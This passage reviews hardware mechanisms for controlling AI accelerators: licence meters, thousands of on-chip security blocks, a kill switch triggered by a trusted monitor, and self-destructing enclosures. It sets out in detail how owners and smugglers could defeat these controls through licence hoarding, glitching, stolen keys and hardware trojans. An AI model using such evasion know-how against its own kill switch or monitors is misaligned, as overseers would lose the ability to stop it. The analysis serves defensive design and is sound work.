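A failure at the authorizer would be harder to work around. If its signing system went down, no owner could renew, so each licence would have to outlast the authorizer's longest plausible outage. To guard against theft of the signing key, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds. One regulator's broken computer could stop the fleet if every signature were compulsory, but under a two-thirds rule renewals could continue while some regulators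 were unable to sign.

This suggests licences of one or two weeks, provided that owners can renew them well before they expire. The 18-day licence from the example with 100 spare bits is close to that. A chip with only 10 spare bits could not run on such short licences for five years, and would need the nonce-based scheme.

Owners could also save up licences. Petrie wants chips to store more than one so that work does not stop at each renewal, but owners could store far more than that requires. If an authorizer sent a one-week licence every week to an owner who ran the chip half the time, the owner would have about 26 unused licences after a year, enough for six months of continuous work. If a regulator then refused further licences in an emergency, the chip could keep running for another six months.

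To fix this, the authorizer can demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. This works only if the chip's signing key stays secret, and the attacks on server enclaves showed that such keys can leak. A cruder rule would be to send a new licence only after the owner returns a signed reading showing that the meter is nearly empty, but signing that reading requires the same key. The one-way memory at least limits the total number of licences, because a chip with no unburnt bits left cannot accept another.

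### Halting or slowing to 1%

Petrie's chip stops computing when its allowance runs out. In RAND's scheme, a chip would instead drop to 1% of its performance. The difference matters little to a smuggler who wants to train a large model. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days to do 10^25 operations, and at 1% of that speed they would need nearly eight years.

The milder response is better for an honest owner. An accelerator running at 1% can still report faults and show an engineer why its licence has lapsed. It can also save unfinished work, though a copy that normally takes one minute might take well over an hour. If the lapse was the authorizer's fault, that extra time could allow the owner to pause a training run instead of losing part of it.

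A slowed chip still runs whatever programs its owner gives it, so an attacker can try things out and measure any gain. Nvidia's mining limiter slowed chips in this way, and miners got from 50% of the full mining rate to 70% and eventually to 100%. A halted chip gives an attacker less to work with because it accepts only licences and firmware. A reasonable compromise would be to let the chip run at 1% of full speed for a day or two after its licence lapsed, then halt it until it received another. The firmware would have to record the start of that period in one-way memory, or the owner could begin it again by restarting the chip.

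### What the design needs from the hardware

Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important. The chip must verify its firmware and refuse old versions, and it must have permanent memory that is hard for an attacker to alter. Petrie rates three others as moderately important: attestation, several independent meters, and tamper evidence or a tamper response.

Nvidia's H100 brief lists secure boot and rollback protection, which cover the first requirement fairly well, as well as key revocation. The chip must have some secure permanent memory, because rollback protection needs it to store the minimum firmware version. But the brief does not state how much of this memory is spare, and the length of every licence depends on that amount.

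Nvidia could retire a stolen signing key by issuing an update that revokes it. This would work well for owners who wanted their chips protected, but an owner who planned to use the stolen key would not install the update.

The same difficulty affects accelerators already in use, because their owners would have to install firmware that restricts them. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of keeping a warranty or a favourable status for future purchases, with attestation to prove that the owner had raised the chip's minimum firmware version. These are good incentives for a large cloud company, but a smuggler has no warranty or export status to lose. Chips smuggled before the update would therefore keep working, like the RTX 3060s whose owners kept the leaked driver.

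### Physical attacks and the missing prototype

Petrie concedes that the firmware design is open to physical attack. An attacker might interfere with the signals that reach the meter, stop the chip from comparing the meter with its allowance, or disable the halt. To detect meter tampering, Petrie suggests comparing several readings. A mismatch would have to carry a penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the licence, because an attacker could otherwise keep trying. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would face the same penalty and use up another bit of one-way memory.

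For the other two attacks, Petrie offers mostly general advice, because the defence depends on details of the chip that its manufacturer has not published. Petrie recommends making the usage check part of an operation that the chip performs often and cannot easily do without. A later design by Petrie builds thousands of licence checks into the chip's circuits.

Petrie argued in 2024, without a chip to test, that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The attacks on server memory have since used a $159 device to defeat protections in some of the most widely used server processors. They targeted encrypted memory and would not by themselves reset a licence meter, but they are a reason to measure the cost of physical attacks before relying on the firmware design against anyone willing to open a server.

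Nobody can measure those costs without a working prototype to attack. Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months to develop and that a more robust version would take six months. Two years later, in April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research and development, citing a lack of working prototypes.

If Petrie's estimate is even roughly right, writing the code is not the main obstacle. An H100 starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, so outside researchers cannot load a licence check onto one without Nvidia's help. They could build the same logic around an open security chip such as OpenTitan and look for errors in how it handles licences, but they would not learn how many spare bits an H100 has, or whether someone with physical access to the board could stop the chip from halting.

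## Thousands of off-switches built into one chip

Petrie's firmware design checks each licence in one place, so an attacker who got past that check could use the whole accelerator. In September 2025 Petrie published a design that places thousands of copies of the check across the chip. Each copy is a small circuit, called a security block, that controls a piece of logic the chip needs and stops that logic when the block's own allowance runs out. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to succeed thousands of times without damaging the chip, whereas one success is normally enough.

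### How a security block works

When somebody switches the accelerator on, every block has an allowance of zero and the logic it controls does not run. Each block then goes through these steps:

1. It generates a random 128-bit number, which serves as a nonce.
2. A small processor elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
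3. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the logic stops.

The random numbers come from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches back and forth with slightly irregular timing. The authorizer's public key sits in mask ROM, memory that the factory fixes in the chip's wiring, so nobody can change the key afterwards. The block also does not rely on anything outside itself. An attacker who took over the processor that carries the messages could discard or alter a licence, but the block would then stay locked.

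A block can control almost anything the chip needs to work. Petrie's simplest example is a junction in the chip's internal network that sends data left if the data's address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Petrie proposes putting the junction's transistors right beside those for the licence check, so that an attempt to cut out the check would risk breaking the junction.

The allowance disappears when the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs an accelerator to move it gets a chip that will not run. Under the firmware design, the thief could use any licences the owner had stored. Honest owners also need new licences after every power cut. Restarting a cluster of 10,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each would take 100 million new licences. An authorizer who signed 100,000 a second would need about 17 minutes to issue them.

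Each block counts only its own operations, so a block in a busy part of the chip would use up its allowance before one in a quiet part. The authorizer would have to set the allowance based on the busiest blocks, or the chip would stop early.

### Size and traffic

Most of each block is a signature-checking circuit, which Petrie estimates at about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

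The figure of 9,000 gates comes from Wenger and Hutter's *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes a processor of 8,958 gates. It works with 163-bit numbers, and engineers now usually choose 256 bits for this type of signature, so a modern block would be larger. The main calculation takes 285,000 clock cycles. Checking a signature takes roughly two such calculations, or about a third of a millisecond at 1.7 gigahertz, which hardly matters for a licence that lasts a day. Even if the longer numbers doubled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would still use only 1% of the chip's transistors.

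The messages are more of a nuisance. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes per chip at every renewal. Petrie gives about 10 kilobytes, which would be right for a chip with several hundred blocks. Either amount is tiny for a data centre, but Petrie expects operators who keep their most sensitive machines off the internet to object. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a compromised chip could hide stolen information among its nonces.

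If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block needed a new licence twice a day, the authorizer would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. The machines that hold the signing key, which would be the most heavily guarded part of the system, would therefore also be among the busiest.

### Preventing the reuse of old licences

An owner could use an old licence again if a block ever produced the same nonce twice. Petrie estimates this risk for a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks, that renew twice a day for five years:

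1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10^12

That is 3.65 trillion licences. Petrie's paper gives 36 trillion, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error makes no practical difference, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible nonces. The chance that a new one matches an old licence is about 10^-26 with 1,000 blocks per chip and 10^-25 with 10,000. A thief who restarted 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each every second for a year would have about one chance in three billion of opening a single block.

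These odds depend on the random numbers being truly random, which is hard to verify. Petrie therefore proposes some blocks that don't use random numbers. Each would combine its serial number with a count of the licences it had used, and record the count in antifuses, one-time memory elements that a high voltage switches permanently from open to connected. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block, or 20 million on a chip with 10,000 of these blocks. A circuit outside the block would supply the high voltage, and if an attacker disabled that circuit, the count might stop advancing and old licences would work again.

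Another variant avoids public-key cryptography, because a future quantum computer might work out the authorizer's private key from the public one. Each block would instead share a secret 256-bit key with the authorizer, which would use it to answer the block's nonces. Somebody could extract a key from the chip, so Petrie would give every block a different one. The authorizer would need a copy of every key, which for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would make a 320-gigabyte database. Anyone who stole it could license the whole fleet.

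The last variant uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into a block's antifuses and gives the authorizer a copy. For each licence, the block selects 50 positions at random and the authorizer replies with the bits stored there. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone who had recorded them all would know around 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the rest, which takes about 2^25, or 34 million, attempts. Petrie estimates that this would take roughly a year with a one-second delay between attempts.

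That estimate is rough. If every attempt involved a new set of positions, some sets would by chance cover mostly bits already revealed, and the average time would fall to about 20 days. But positions chosen at random overlap, so 100 licences would reveal closer to 3,900 bits than 5,000, which lengthens the average to about two years. A designer could increase the time far more by storing more bits.

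### The odds for the attacker and the owner

If an attacker can defeat one block without damaging the chip 999 times out of 1,000, and each attempt is independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks with the chip intact is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. The last column of the table below applies the cost formula for attacking a fleet to a $30,000 chip, counting only the chips ruined by failed attempts.

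| Chance of defeating one block | Chance of defeating all 10,000 | Value of chips ruined for each one unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.00005 | $660 million |
| 0.9999 | 0.37 | $52,000 |
| 0.99999 | 0.90 | $3,200 |

The protection is enormous in the top row, but most of it is gone by the bottom row. A billion-dollar project with $100,000 to spend on each chip would only have to cut its failure rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. Its engineers would also get 10,000 chances to practise on every chip. Nobody has measured the success rate for a real block.

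The amount of work is a stronger obstacle. If altering one block took an hour on a machine that cost $200 an hour (both figures are invented), unlocking a chip with 10,000 blocks would cost $2 million, even if every attempt succeeded. Petrie adds that the circuits on the newest chips are finer than most common editing tools can resolve. An attacker would do much better to find one weakness that unlocks every block.

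Adding more blocks also multiplies the owner's risk of an accidental shutdown. If each block wrongly locks once in a million years, a chip with 10,000 blocks has a 1% chance of stopping in any given year. That would be a serious burden in a large cluster.

A designer could let the chip keep working after it loses a few blocks, for instance by including spare circuits. The next table keeps the attacker's 0.999 success rate and the owner's one failure per block per million years.

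| Blocks a chip can lose and still work | Chance that an attack on the chip succeeds | Chips that stop wrongly within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 58% | Practically none |

Allowing for one or two lost blocks seems worthwhile, because it nearly eliminates false alarms and still stops most attacks. Raising the allowance to ten removes the protection, even though ten is only a thousandth of the total.

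Petrie is inconsistent about how many blocks an attacker must defeat: "every single security block" in the paper's introduction, but only a majority in its description of the design. The difference matters a great deal, because a method that worked on 60% of blocks would almost always defeat a majority of them. Which requirement applies depends on what the blocks control. Manufacturers routinely sell accelerators with some faulty cores turned off, so a block that guards one core out of many protects little more than that core. To protect the whole chip, the blocks would have to guard parts that every program must use, such as the network between the cores and the memory. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every route.

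### Ways to open every block at once

All of this arithmetic assumes that blocks fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that some shared weakness opens all of them, the attacker's overall chance is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.01

which is about 200 times the chance from independent attacks alone. Adding more blocks would not reduce it. A shared weakness would also work on every chip of the same design, so the attacker would have to find it only once.

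The most likely source is a design flaw, because all the blocks of one type are copies of one circuit and would share it. AMD's server and desktop processors had a flaw of this sort. They check a signature before accepting an update to their microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside the chip. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) describes a weakness in that check, found by Google researchers, that affected every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Computer makers could repair it with new start-up firmware, but a check built into the wiring of a security block could not be repaired that way.

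*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a broader criticism of using the same chip to run AI work and to police it. It predicts that, without a major effort, such mechanisms, especially complicated ones, "will likely have irreparable design flaws". The only fix might be to replace the chips, which the paper estimates would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s. It suggests moving the checks to separate hardware. That could work for an owner who agrees to inspections, but a thief would leave that hardware behind.

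To guard against a shared flaw, Petrie proposes mixing several block designs on each chip, including the three variants and different signature schemes, so that a flaw in one type would leave the others locked. Software engineers once hoped for similar protection from having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this hope by comparing 27 versions of a program that students had written independently from one specification. Different people sometimes made the same mistake, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains, so the versions did not fail independently. Mixing designs should still help, but multiplying their separate chances of failure would exaggerate the benefit. Mixing designs also increases the risk to honest owners, because a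 fault in any one type could stop their chips.

Blocks on the same chip also share a power supply. An attacker who disturbs the voltage can reach thousands of blocks at once, so this should not be counted as thousands of separate attempts. Petrie proposes having each block run its check at a random moment, so that one disturbance could not disrupt every check, and adding detectors that reset the allowance. Both measures seem sensible but need testing against a real power supply.

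### Stolen keys and compromised factories

A thief with the authorizer's private key would not need to attack the chip, because every block would accept the thief's licences as genuine. The public key is fixed in mask ROM, so the authorizer could not revoke the stolen private key on chips already made.

Intel's Boot Guard, a form of secure boot, has the same limitation because it relies on a public key that the manufacturer fuses into the chipset. In 2023, private keys for Boot Guard leaked from the computer maker MSI. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) reports that one of them was also found on devices from HP, Lenovo and three other companies. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips, which would limit the damage from such a leak. With ten batches of equal size, one stolen key would unlock a tenth of the chips.

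A compromised factory could weaken every block during manufacture. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors* describes a demonstration on the design of an Intel random-number generator. The researchers' hidden change cut the generator's unpredictability from 128 bits to any number they chose, and its output still passed both its own test and NIST's standard tests.

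A change like that would make the main block design insecure. With only 32 unpredictable bits, a block could produce just 4.3 billion possible nonces. An owner who had saved a year's licences from 1,000 chips would have 7.3 billion, enough to answer about four-fifths of those nonces. The blocks would still appear to work normally. This is a good reason to include Petrie's variant without random numbers.

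Petrie's main defence against the factory is to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare images of them with the design. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on chips from four manufacturing generations. According to Electronics For You, they found every alteration on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips, with about 500 false positives among more than 1.5 million circuit cells. They had trouble at 28 nanometres, where small impurities could obscure a whole row of cells. Current AI accelerators have much finer features, so the method would have to improve considerably.

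Designers can also try to leave no room on a chip for added circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on a 7-nanometre process, in which four teams with 23 designers in total tried to protect chip layouts from a team of three attackers. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Ansari's objections

Ansari sees redundancy as the strength of Petrie's design, but its weakness is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A separate enforcement processor could sit inside one hardened enclosure. Ansari favours this option for international agreements, although the processor would be a single point of failure.

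Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. That number leaves few for glitch detectors, which sense disturbances in the power supply, or for circuits that stop power use and timing from revealing secrets. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that such protection takes space, power and design effort.

The objection is strongest for the variants that store secrets. A block that only checks signatures stores none, so it can do without much of this protection, though it still needs to resist glitches. There is also more space than the figure for one block implies. If full protection made each block five times larger, 10,000 of them would take 2.5% of an H100's transistors, and a designer could use fewer. Design effort may be a bigger constraint than space, since Petrie admits that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout.

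Ansari rates off-switches as still needing research and development, which corresponds to technology readiness level 2 or 3 on a scale that runs to 9.

### A single module that waits for a stop signal

A senior thesis at Princeton University uses a simpler mechanism and has gone further towards working hardware. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a single module that disables or slows a GPU when an external trusted monitor sends a stop signal. The module scans data on its way to the GPU's memory for a 64-byte message, which it checks with a secret key stored on the chip. A counter prevents anyone from replaying an old message.

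Forzani implemented the module for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, in RTL, the detailed circuit description that engineers use to simulate a chip and later manufacture it. The module accepted genuine messages, rejected replayed ones and switched the GPU's state as intended. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a microsecond at 1.7 gigahertz, and the module would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton thesis from the same month, describes a milder mechanism, also built in RTL, that slows a GPU by cutting off some of its shared memory.

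Forzani's module is meant to let a machine's operator stop a misbehaving AI system. Software on the machine, including the AI model, has no interface for turning the module off. A smuggler, however, could block the module's stop message as easily as any other stop command. Forzani tried hiding the message in ordinary sentences, but found that statistical analysis could expose those sentences. An attacker with physical access to the chip would also have only one module to defeat and one secret key to extract.

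### If the authorizer loses its keys

If the authorizer's private key were destroyed, nobody could sign another licence, and each chip with Petrie's blocks would stop for good when its allowance ended or its power went off. The accelerators would be undamaged, but even owners who had obeyed every rule could no longer use them. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, inside hardware security modules like IBM's cards. Each extra backup makes losing the key less likely but gives thieves another copy to steal.

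Splitting the key among several parties can reduce both risks if the authorizer does not need every party's share. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had split the key to its board election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his share, and the association had to void the election (Schneier on Security, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Its members voted again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). Turner, writing for the news site Digit, reports that the association then adopted a rule requiring only two of the three trustees.

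The usual method for a two-of-three rule uses a straight line, which any two of its points determine. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each trustee holds a different point on the line. Any two trustees can draw the line and find the secret, but one point leaves every height possible. A rule that requires three parties uses a curve with three unknowns instead of a line. A signing system can produce a signature from the parts without assembling the whole key, so no single machine would hold it. The blocks would receive an ordinary signature and need no extra circuitry.

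The table shows how much the rule matters, assuming each party has a 2% chance of losing its part over the life of the chips and a separate 2% chance of having it stolen. Both figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can sign | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 2% |
| Three holders, all needed | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Three holders, any two needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |
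| Five holders, any three needed | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Requiring all three parties makes theft very unlikely but nearly triples the risk of losing the fleet. Requiring any three of five makes both risks far lower than with a single holder. These figures again assume that the parties' risks are independent, but parties who bought the same model of security module could all lose their parts to the same fault. If the parties were governments, one might also refuse to sign or fail to answer. Ansari rates shared control of training runs, a closely related idea, as speculative, partly because nobody has settled what should happen when a party does not respond.

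### What a test chip would have to show

Petrie has published a design and an analysis of possible attacks, but no working chip. Engineers could test much of the logic cheaply in simulation, perhaps on the small GPU designs that Forzani used. They could lock random groups of blocks and look for programs that still ran, which would reveal routes the blocks did not guard. They could also measure how long a chip takes to collect 10,000 licences and start again.

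Other questions can only be answered by testing fabricated chips. To show with 95% confidence that a block wrongly locks less than once in a million years, engineers would have to watch about 3 million blocks, or 300 chips with 10,000 blocks each, for a year without a failure. Ageing the chips faster with heat could shorten the test. Engineers would also need to check whether thousands of ring oscillators placed close together still produce independent random numbers when an attacker can disturb their power supply.

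The attacker's success rate per block would be the most valuable measurement, but it would be expensive to obtain. Showing that an attack fails at least once in a thousand attempts takes several thousand attempts, and at the hypothetical price of $200 each, 3,000 would cost $600,000. A cheap test chip from an older production line would be unsuitable because its larger circuits would be easier to edit than an accelerator's. The testers would have to attack blocks made on the same process as the real product, then try to open many at once through the power supply.

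## Sealed enclosures that disable the accelerator when opened

Petrie's security blocks leave the chip exposed and rely on the number of locks inside it. The alternative is to enclose the whole accelerator, as IBM does with its coprocessors, and add a response that can permanently disable it. The best-developed proposal of this sort is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, based on a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple. Petrie and colleagues described it in April 2025 for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

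The enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a small "guarantee processor", which checks the data and instructions going in and out. Suppose an owner has agreed not to train any model with more than 10^25 operations. The guarantee processors on all the owner's chips count operations, combine their counts and sign a statement for the regulator that the total stayed below the limit, without revealing the exact total or the model. In a stricter setting, the guarantee processor also blocks work that would break a rule.

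If someone breaches the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs these statements. It can also ruin the accelerator.

An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), was stricter, making destruction essential and requiring "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without leaving the device permanently inoperable. It also predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 with a concerted effort. Petrie and colleagues widened the definition in 2025 to include weaker designs and expect early versions to compromise on security. One prototype existed by then, but it measured an accelerator's power use and had no self-destruct mechanism.

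### Records of past use and promises about future use

Tamper evidence is enough for an owner who wants to use an accelerator's records to prove what it did last month. An inspector who finds a broken seal can disregard the records and ask what the owner was hiding, and it makes little difference whether the inspector finds it on the day of the breach or weeks later.

Tamper evidence does much less to secure a promise about future use, because the owner may gain more by breaking the promise than it loses by being caught. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days, and the owner of 10,000 accelerators opens the enclosures just after a visit and disconnects the guarantee processors. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, the chips could do 3.1 × 10^25 operations before the next visit, which is three times the European Union's threshold for a high-impact model. The owner would already have trained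 the model by the time the inspectors discovered the breach.

Cameras could reveal the breach within minutes, but somebody would still have to take the chips away, and a government that had decided to break a treaty would not hand them over. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the accelerator before an attacker can remove the guarantee logic.

### Three ways to ruin a chip

Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to disable the chip. Capacitors could release stored electric charge into the chip at a voltage that destroys its circuits. Antifuses spread through the chip could permanently change it to a configuration that does not work. Nanothermite, which reacts very quickly and gives off intense heat, could burn the chip's surface. They give no test results for any of these methods, so most of this comparison is estimated from how each one works.

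| | Capacitors | Antifuses | Nanothermite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A fraction of a second, if already charged | Milliseconds or more, depending on how many switch at once | A fraction of a second after ignition |
| Completeness | Uncertain, since some circuits may survive | High, if the chip needs them everywhere | High wherever the material touches the circuits |
| Safety | Risk of electric shock during repairs | Little danger to people | Risk of fire and burns, in use and in transit |
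| Fits existing accelerators | Yes | No | Possibly, but it would sit on the surface that sheds heat |

Speed is probably the easiest requirement to meet. If each antifuse took 10 microseconds to switch and the chip could switch a thousand at a time (both figures are invented), switching a million would take 10 milliseconds. A drill moving at one millimetre per second would advance a hundredth of a millimetre in that time. The wall can also stand some distance from the chip, which gives the circuit more time.

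Disabling the chip completely is harder. An accelerator can work with some of its cores turned off, so a voltage surge that destroyed a third of them might leave a slower but still useful chip. Antifuses would be more reliable because designers could put them in circuits that every program needs, but they require a new main die. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such a change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to reach most of the hardware used for frontier development.

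All three methods need stored energy, so an attacker could unplug the accelerator and wait for its battery to run down before opening it. The 2024 memo describes a drastic solution: a powered circuit holds back the nanothermite, so that any loss of power ignites it. The accelerator would then have to stay powered during transport, and a flat battery would start a fire, perhaps on an aircraft. Airlines and insurers seem unlikely to accept this.

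Capacitors should be tested first because they are the only one of the three options that clearly fits accelerators already on sale. Engineers could discharge them into a few dozen old chips and measure how much computing power remained.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a cheaper stopgap, in which the machine wipes the memory holding its start-up code when sensors detect an intruder. The hardware would remain intact, so an attacker with a copy of the code might be able to reinstall it.

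### Walls that double as keys

A PUF enclosure needs no explosive, capacitor or battery, because a hole in its wall destroys the key that the device derives from the mesh. But Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key might take seconds, which may be too slow to detect an attack in progress. The enclosure would then need ordinary sensors as well, which respond within about a millisecond but require power. The key is also exposed while in use, because it passes through wires and temporary storage that laboratory equipment can sometimes read. A designer could arrange the enclosure so that an attacker would have to break the PUF before reaching those wires.

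Destroying the PUF's key when the enclosure is opened would disable the accelerator only if the key protected something the accelerator needs to run. If the key encrypted the firmware, one leaked unencrypted copy would still allow every accelerator of that model to run, even after its key had been destroyed.

Petrie and Aarne also consider encrypting tuned coefficients, the settings that adjust an accelerator to work properly. These could differ from chip to chip, so a leaked set would be useful for only one accelerator. But an attacker who obtained the manufacturer's procedure for finding them could work out new settings for any chip.

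Neither leak would help an owner fake a record of past use, because the signing key exists only in one device's wall and the manufacturer doesn't need to keep a copy. PUF enclosures therefore look promising for tamper evidence but poor for disabling the accelerator, at least against anyone able to bribe an employee.

### Getting 1,200 watts through a closed wall

IBM can wrap its coprocessor in plastic sheets and filler because the whole card draws about 23 watts. The same wrapping would cook an accelerator. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

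power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

Assume that a 1,200-watt chip sheds its heat through 16 square centimetres. A plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, would add

1,200 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.3 × 0.0016) = 250 °C

which would destroy the chip. A layer of silicon of the same thickness conducts heat over 400 times better and would add about 0.6 °C. A wall between the chip and its cooler could therefore work if it were made of something like silicon, though engineers would have to test the bond between the layers.

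The enclosure can also surround both the chip and its cooler. Air or liquid then carries heat out through openings in the wall, so the wall no longer has to conduct all of it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam, which would let air through but leave no straight path for a tool, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. Liquid cooling needs smaller openings, because liquid flowing through a narrow pipe carries far more heat than air would.

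Their neatest suggestion is a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure. A heat exchanger in the wall would pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would cross the boundary. But any pump or valve inside would be sealed in, and a leak could ruin an accelerator that nobody had attacked.

### Repairs and the size of the enclosure

Data centres regularly replace failed parts, but if technicians can open an enclosure for repairs, an attacker can pretend to be repairing it. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open the enclosure after it is sealed. That is feasible for a single accelerator, which the owner could discard when it failed, but much harder for a rack full of them.

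Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators in trays of four. The table assumes an invented annual failure rate of 3% per accelerator. The last column uses Petrie and Aarne's rough estimates of the share of an H100's computing power needed to encrypt all the data that crosses the enclosure wall.

| Inside one enclosure | Chance of no failed accelerator in five years | Cost of encrypting data that leaves |
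|---|---|---|
| One accelerator and its memory | 86% | 3% |
| A tray of four | 54% | 3% |
| A rack of 72 | 0.002% | 0.5% |

The encryption adds less overhead when the enclosure surrounds a whole rack, because the fastest links between the rack's accelerators stay inside the wall. If the enclosure surrounded only the main die, all the traffic between the accelerator and its memory would cross the wall, and encrypting it would add about 11% overhead.

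A rack could include spare accelerators to take over from failed ones. If 3% of accelerators failed each year, the rack would need 18 spares, a quarter more hardware, for a 95% chance of still having 72 working accelerators after five years. If only 1% failed each year, seven spares would be enough, at a cost of about 10%. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would find an extra cost of 1–2% significant in ordinary circumstances, and an extra 20% significant even with high-level support. Spares are easier to use in a rack like Nvidia's, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

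A larger enclosure also lowers the cost of an attack per accelerator. If breaching a wall without setting off the tamper response cost $100,000, it would add that much to the price of an accelerator enclosed on its own, but only about $1,400 to the price of each accelerator in an enclosed rack of 72.

Large enclosures would be available sooner than small ones. One that matched a standard tray or rack would need few changes when Nvidia introduced new chips. A single tray may be a reasonable compromise, since an owner could afford to scrap all four of its accelerators when too many of them failed. For larger units, inspectors could supervise each repair and reseal the enclosure afterwards, but the owner would have to wait for them.

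### Permissive action links

Nuclear weapons are the best-known precedent for denying a device's function to whoever holds it. The United States fits many of them with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where a rogue unit or an allied government might have seized one. Later versions lock up after a limited number of wrong codes. Custodians of some weapons can also disable essential components without causing a nuclear explosion.

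The precedent shows that a government has trusted this approach with its most dangerous devices for decades. It is weaker evidence of how long such a lock would resist an attacker who has the device, because the circuit designs are secret and no thief is publicly known to have tried to defeat one.

Accelerators are harder to lock than nuclear weapons in most respects. A nuclear weapon works only if many components act in the right order, so damaging a few can leave it useless, whereas an accelerator can lose some of its cores and still compute. A weapon in storage also gives off little heat and needs no fast data links, unlike an accelerator in use, so its designers can bury the lock deep inside. An army would be looking for a stolen weapon, while a smuggler might have years to work on an accelerator undisturbed. The government that owns a weapon also wants its lock to work, but an accelerator's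 owner may be trying to escape the restriction. Accelerators have only one advantage, which is that a regulator could tolerate losing control of a few chips out of thousands, whereas a single unlocked weapon would be a catastrophe.

### AMD's protected Versal chips

The tamper-resistant Versal chips that AMD announced in November 2026 shrink the enclosure to a sensor layer on the back of the silicon.

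AMD's advice for its older chips explains why the new layer is on the back of the chip. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* concerns an attack that uses light to extract secrets from AMD's 7-Series chips. The attack requires specialised laboratory equipment and unrestricted access to the back of the silicon. AMD considers this outside the threat model for those chips and suggests that customers at higher risk add a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure. The new layer builds part of that enclosure into the product. In a press release reprinted by TechPowerUp, AMD presents the layer as a way to save customers the expense of designing their own.

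The announcement specifies only one response to a damaged layer, which is refusing to start. Existing Versal chips can respond to tampering in several ways, and the company building the system chooses among them. AMD's *PLM Secure Lockdown Flow* (2025) lists a lockdown that disconnects the chip's inputs and outputs, which the company can combine with erasing an encryption key. According to AMD's *Battery-Backed RAM Key* (2026), the key is stored in battery-backed static RAM. IBM's cards use a similar arrangement.

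On the standard chips from which AMD derives the protected versions, the lockdown applies only to the platform management controller, the part that starts and supervises the chip, according to AMD's *Secure Lockdown Sequence* (2025). AMD may have changed this for the protected versions.

Letting the builder choose the tamper response makes sense when a defence contractor is protecting its own secrets. An export-controlled accelerator would need a tamper response that its owner could not reconfigure, so AMD's design would have to change before a regulator could rely on it.

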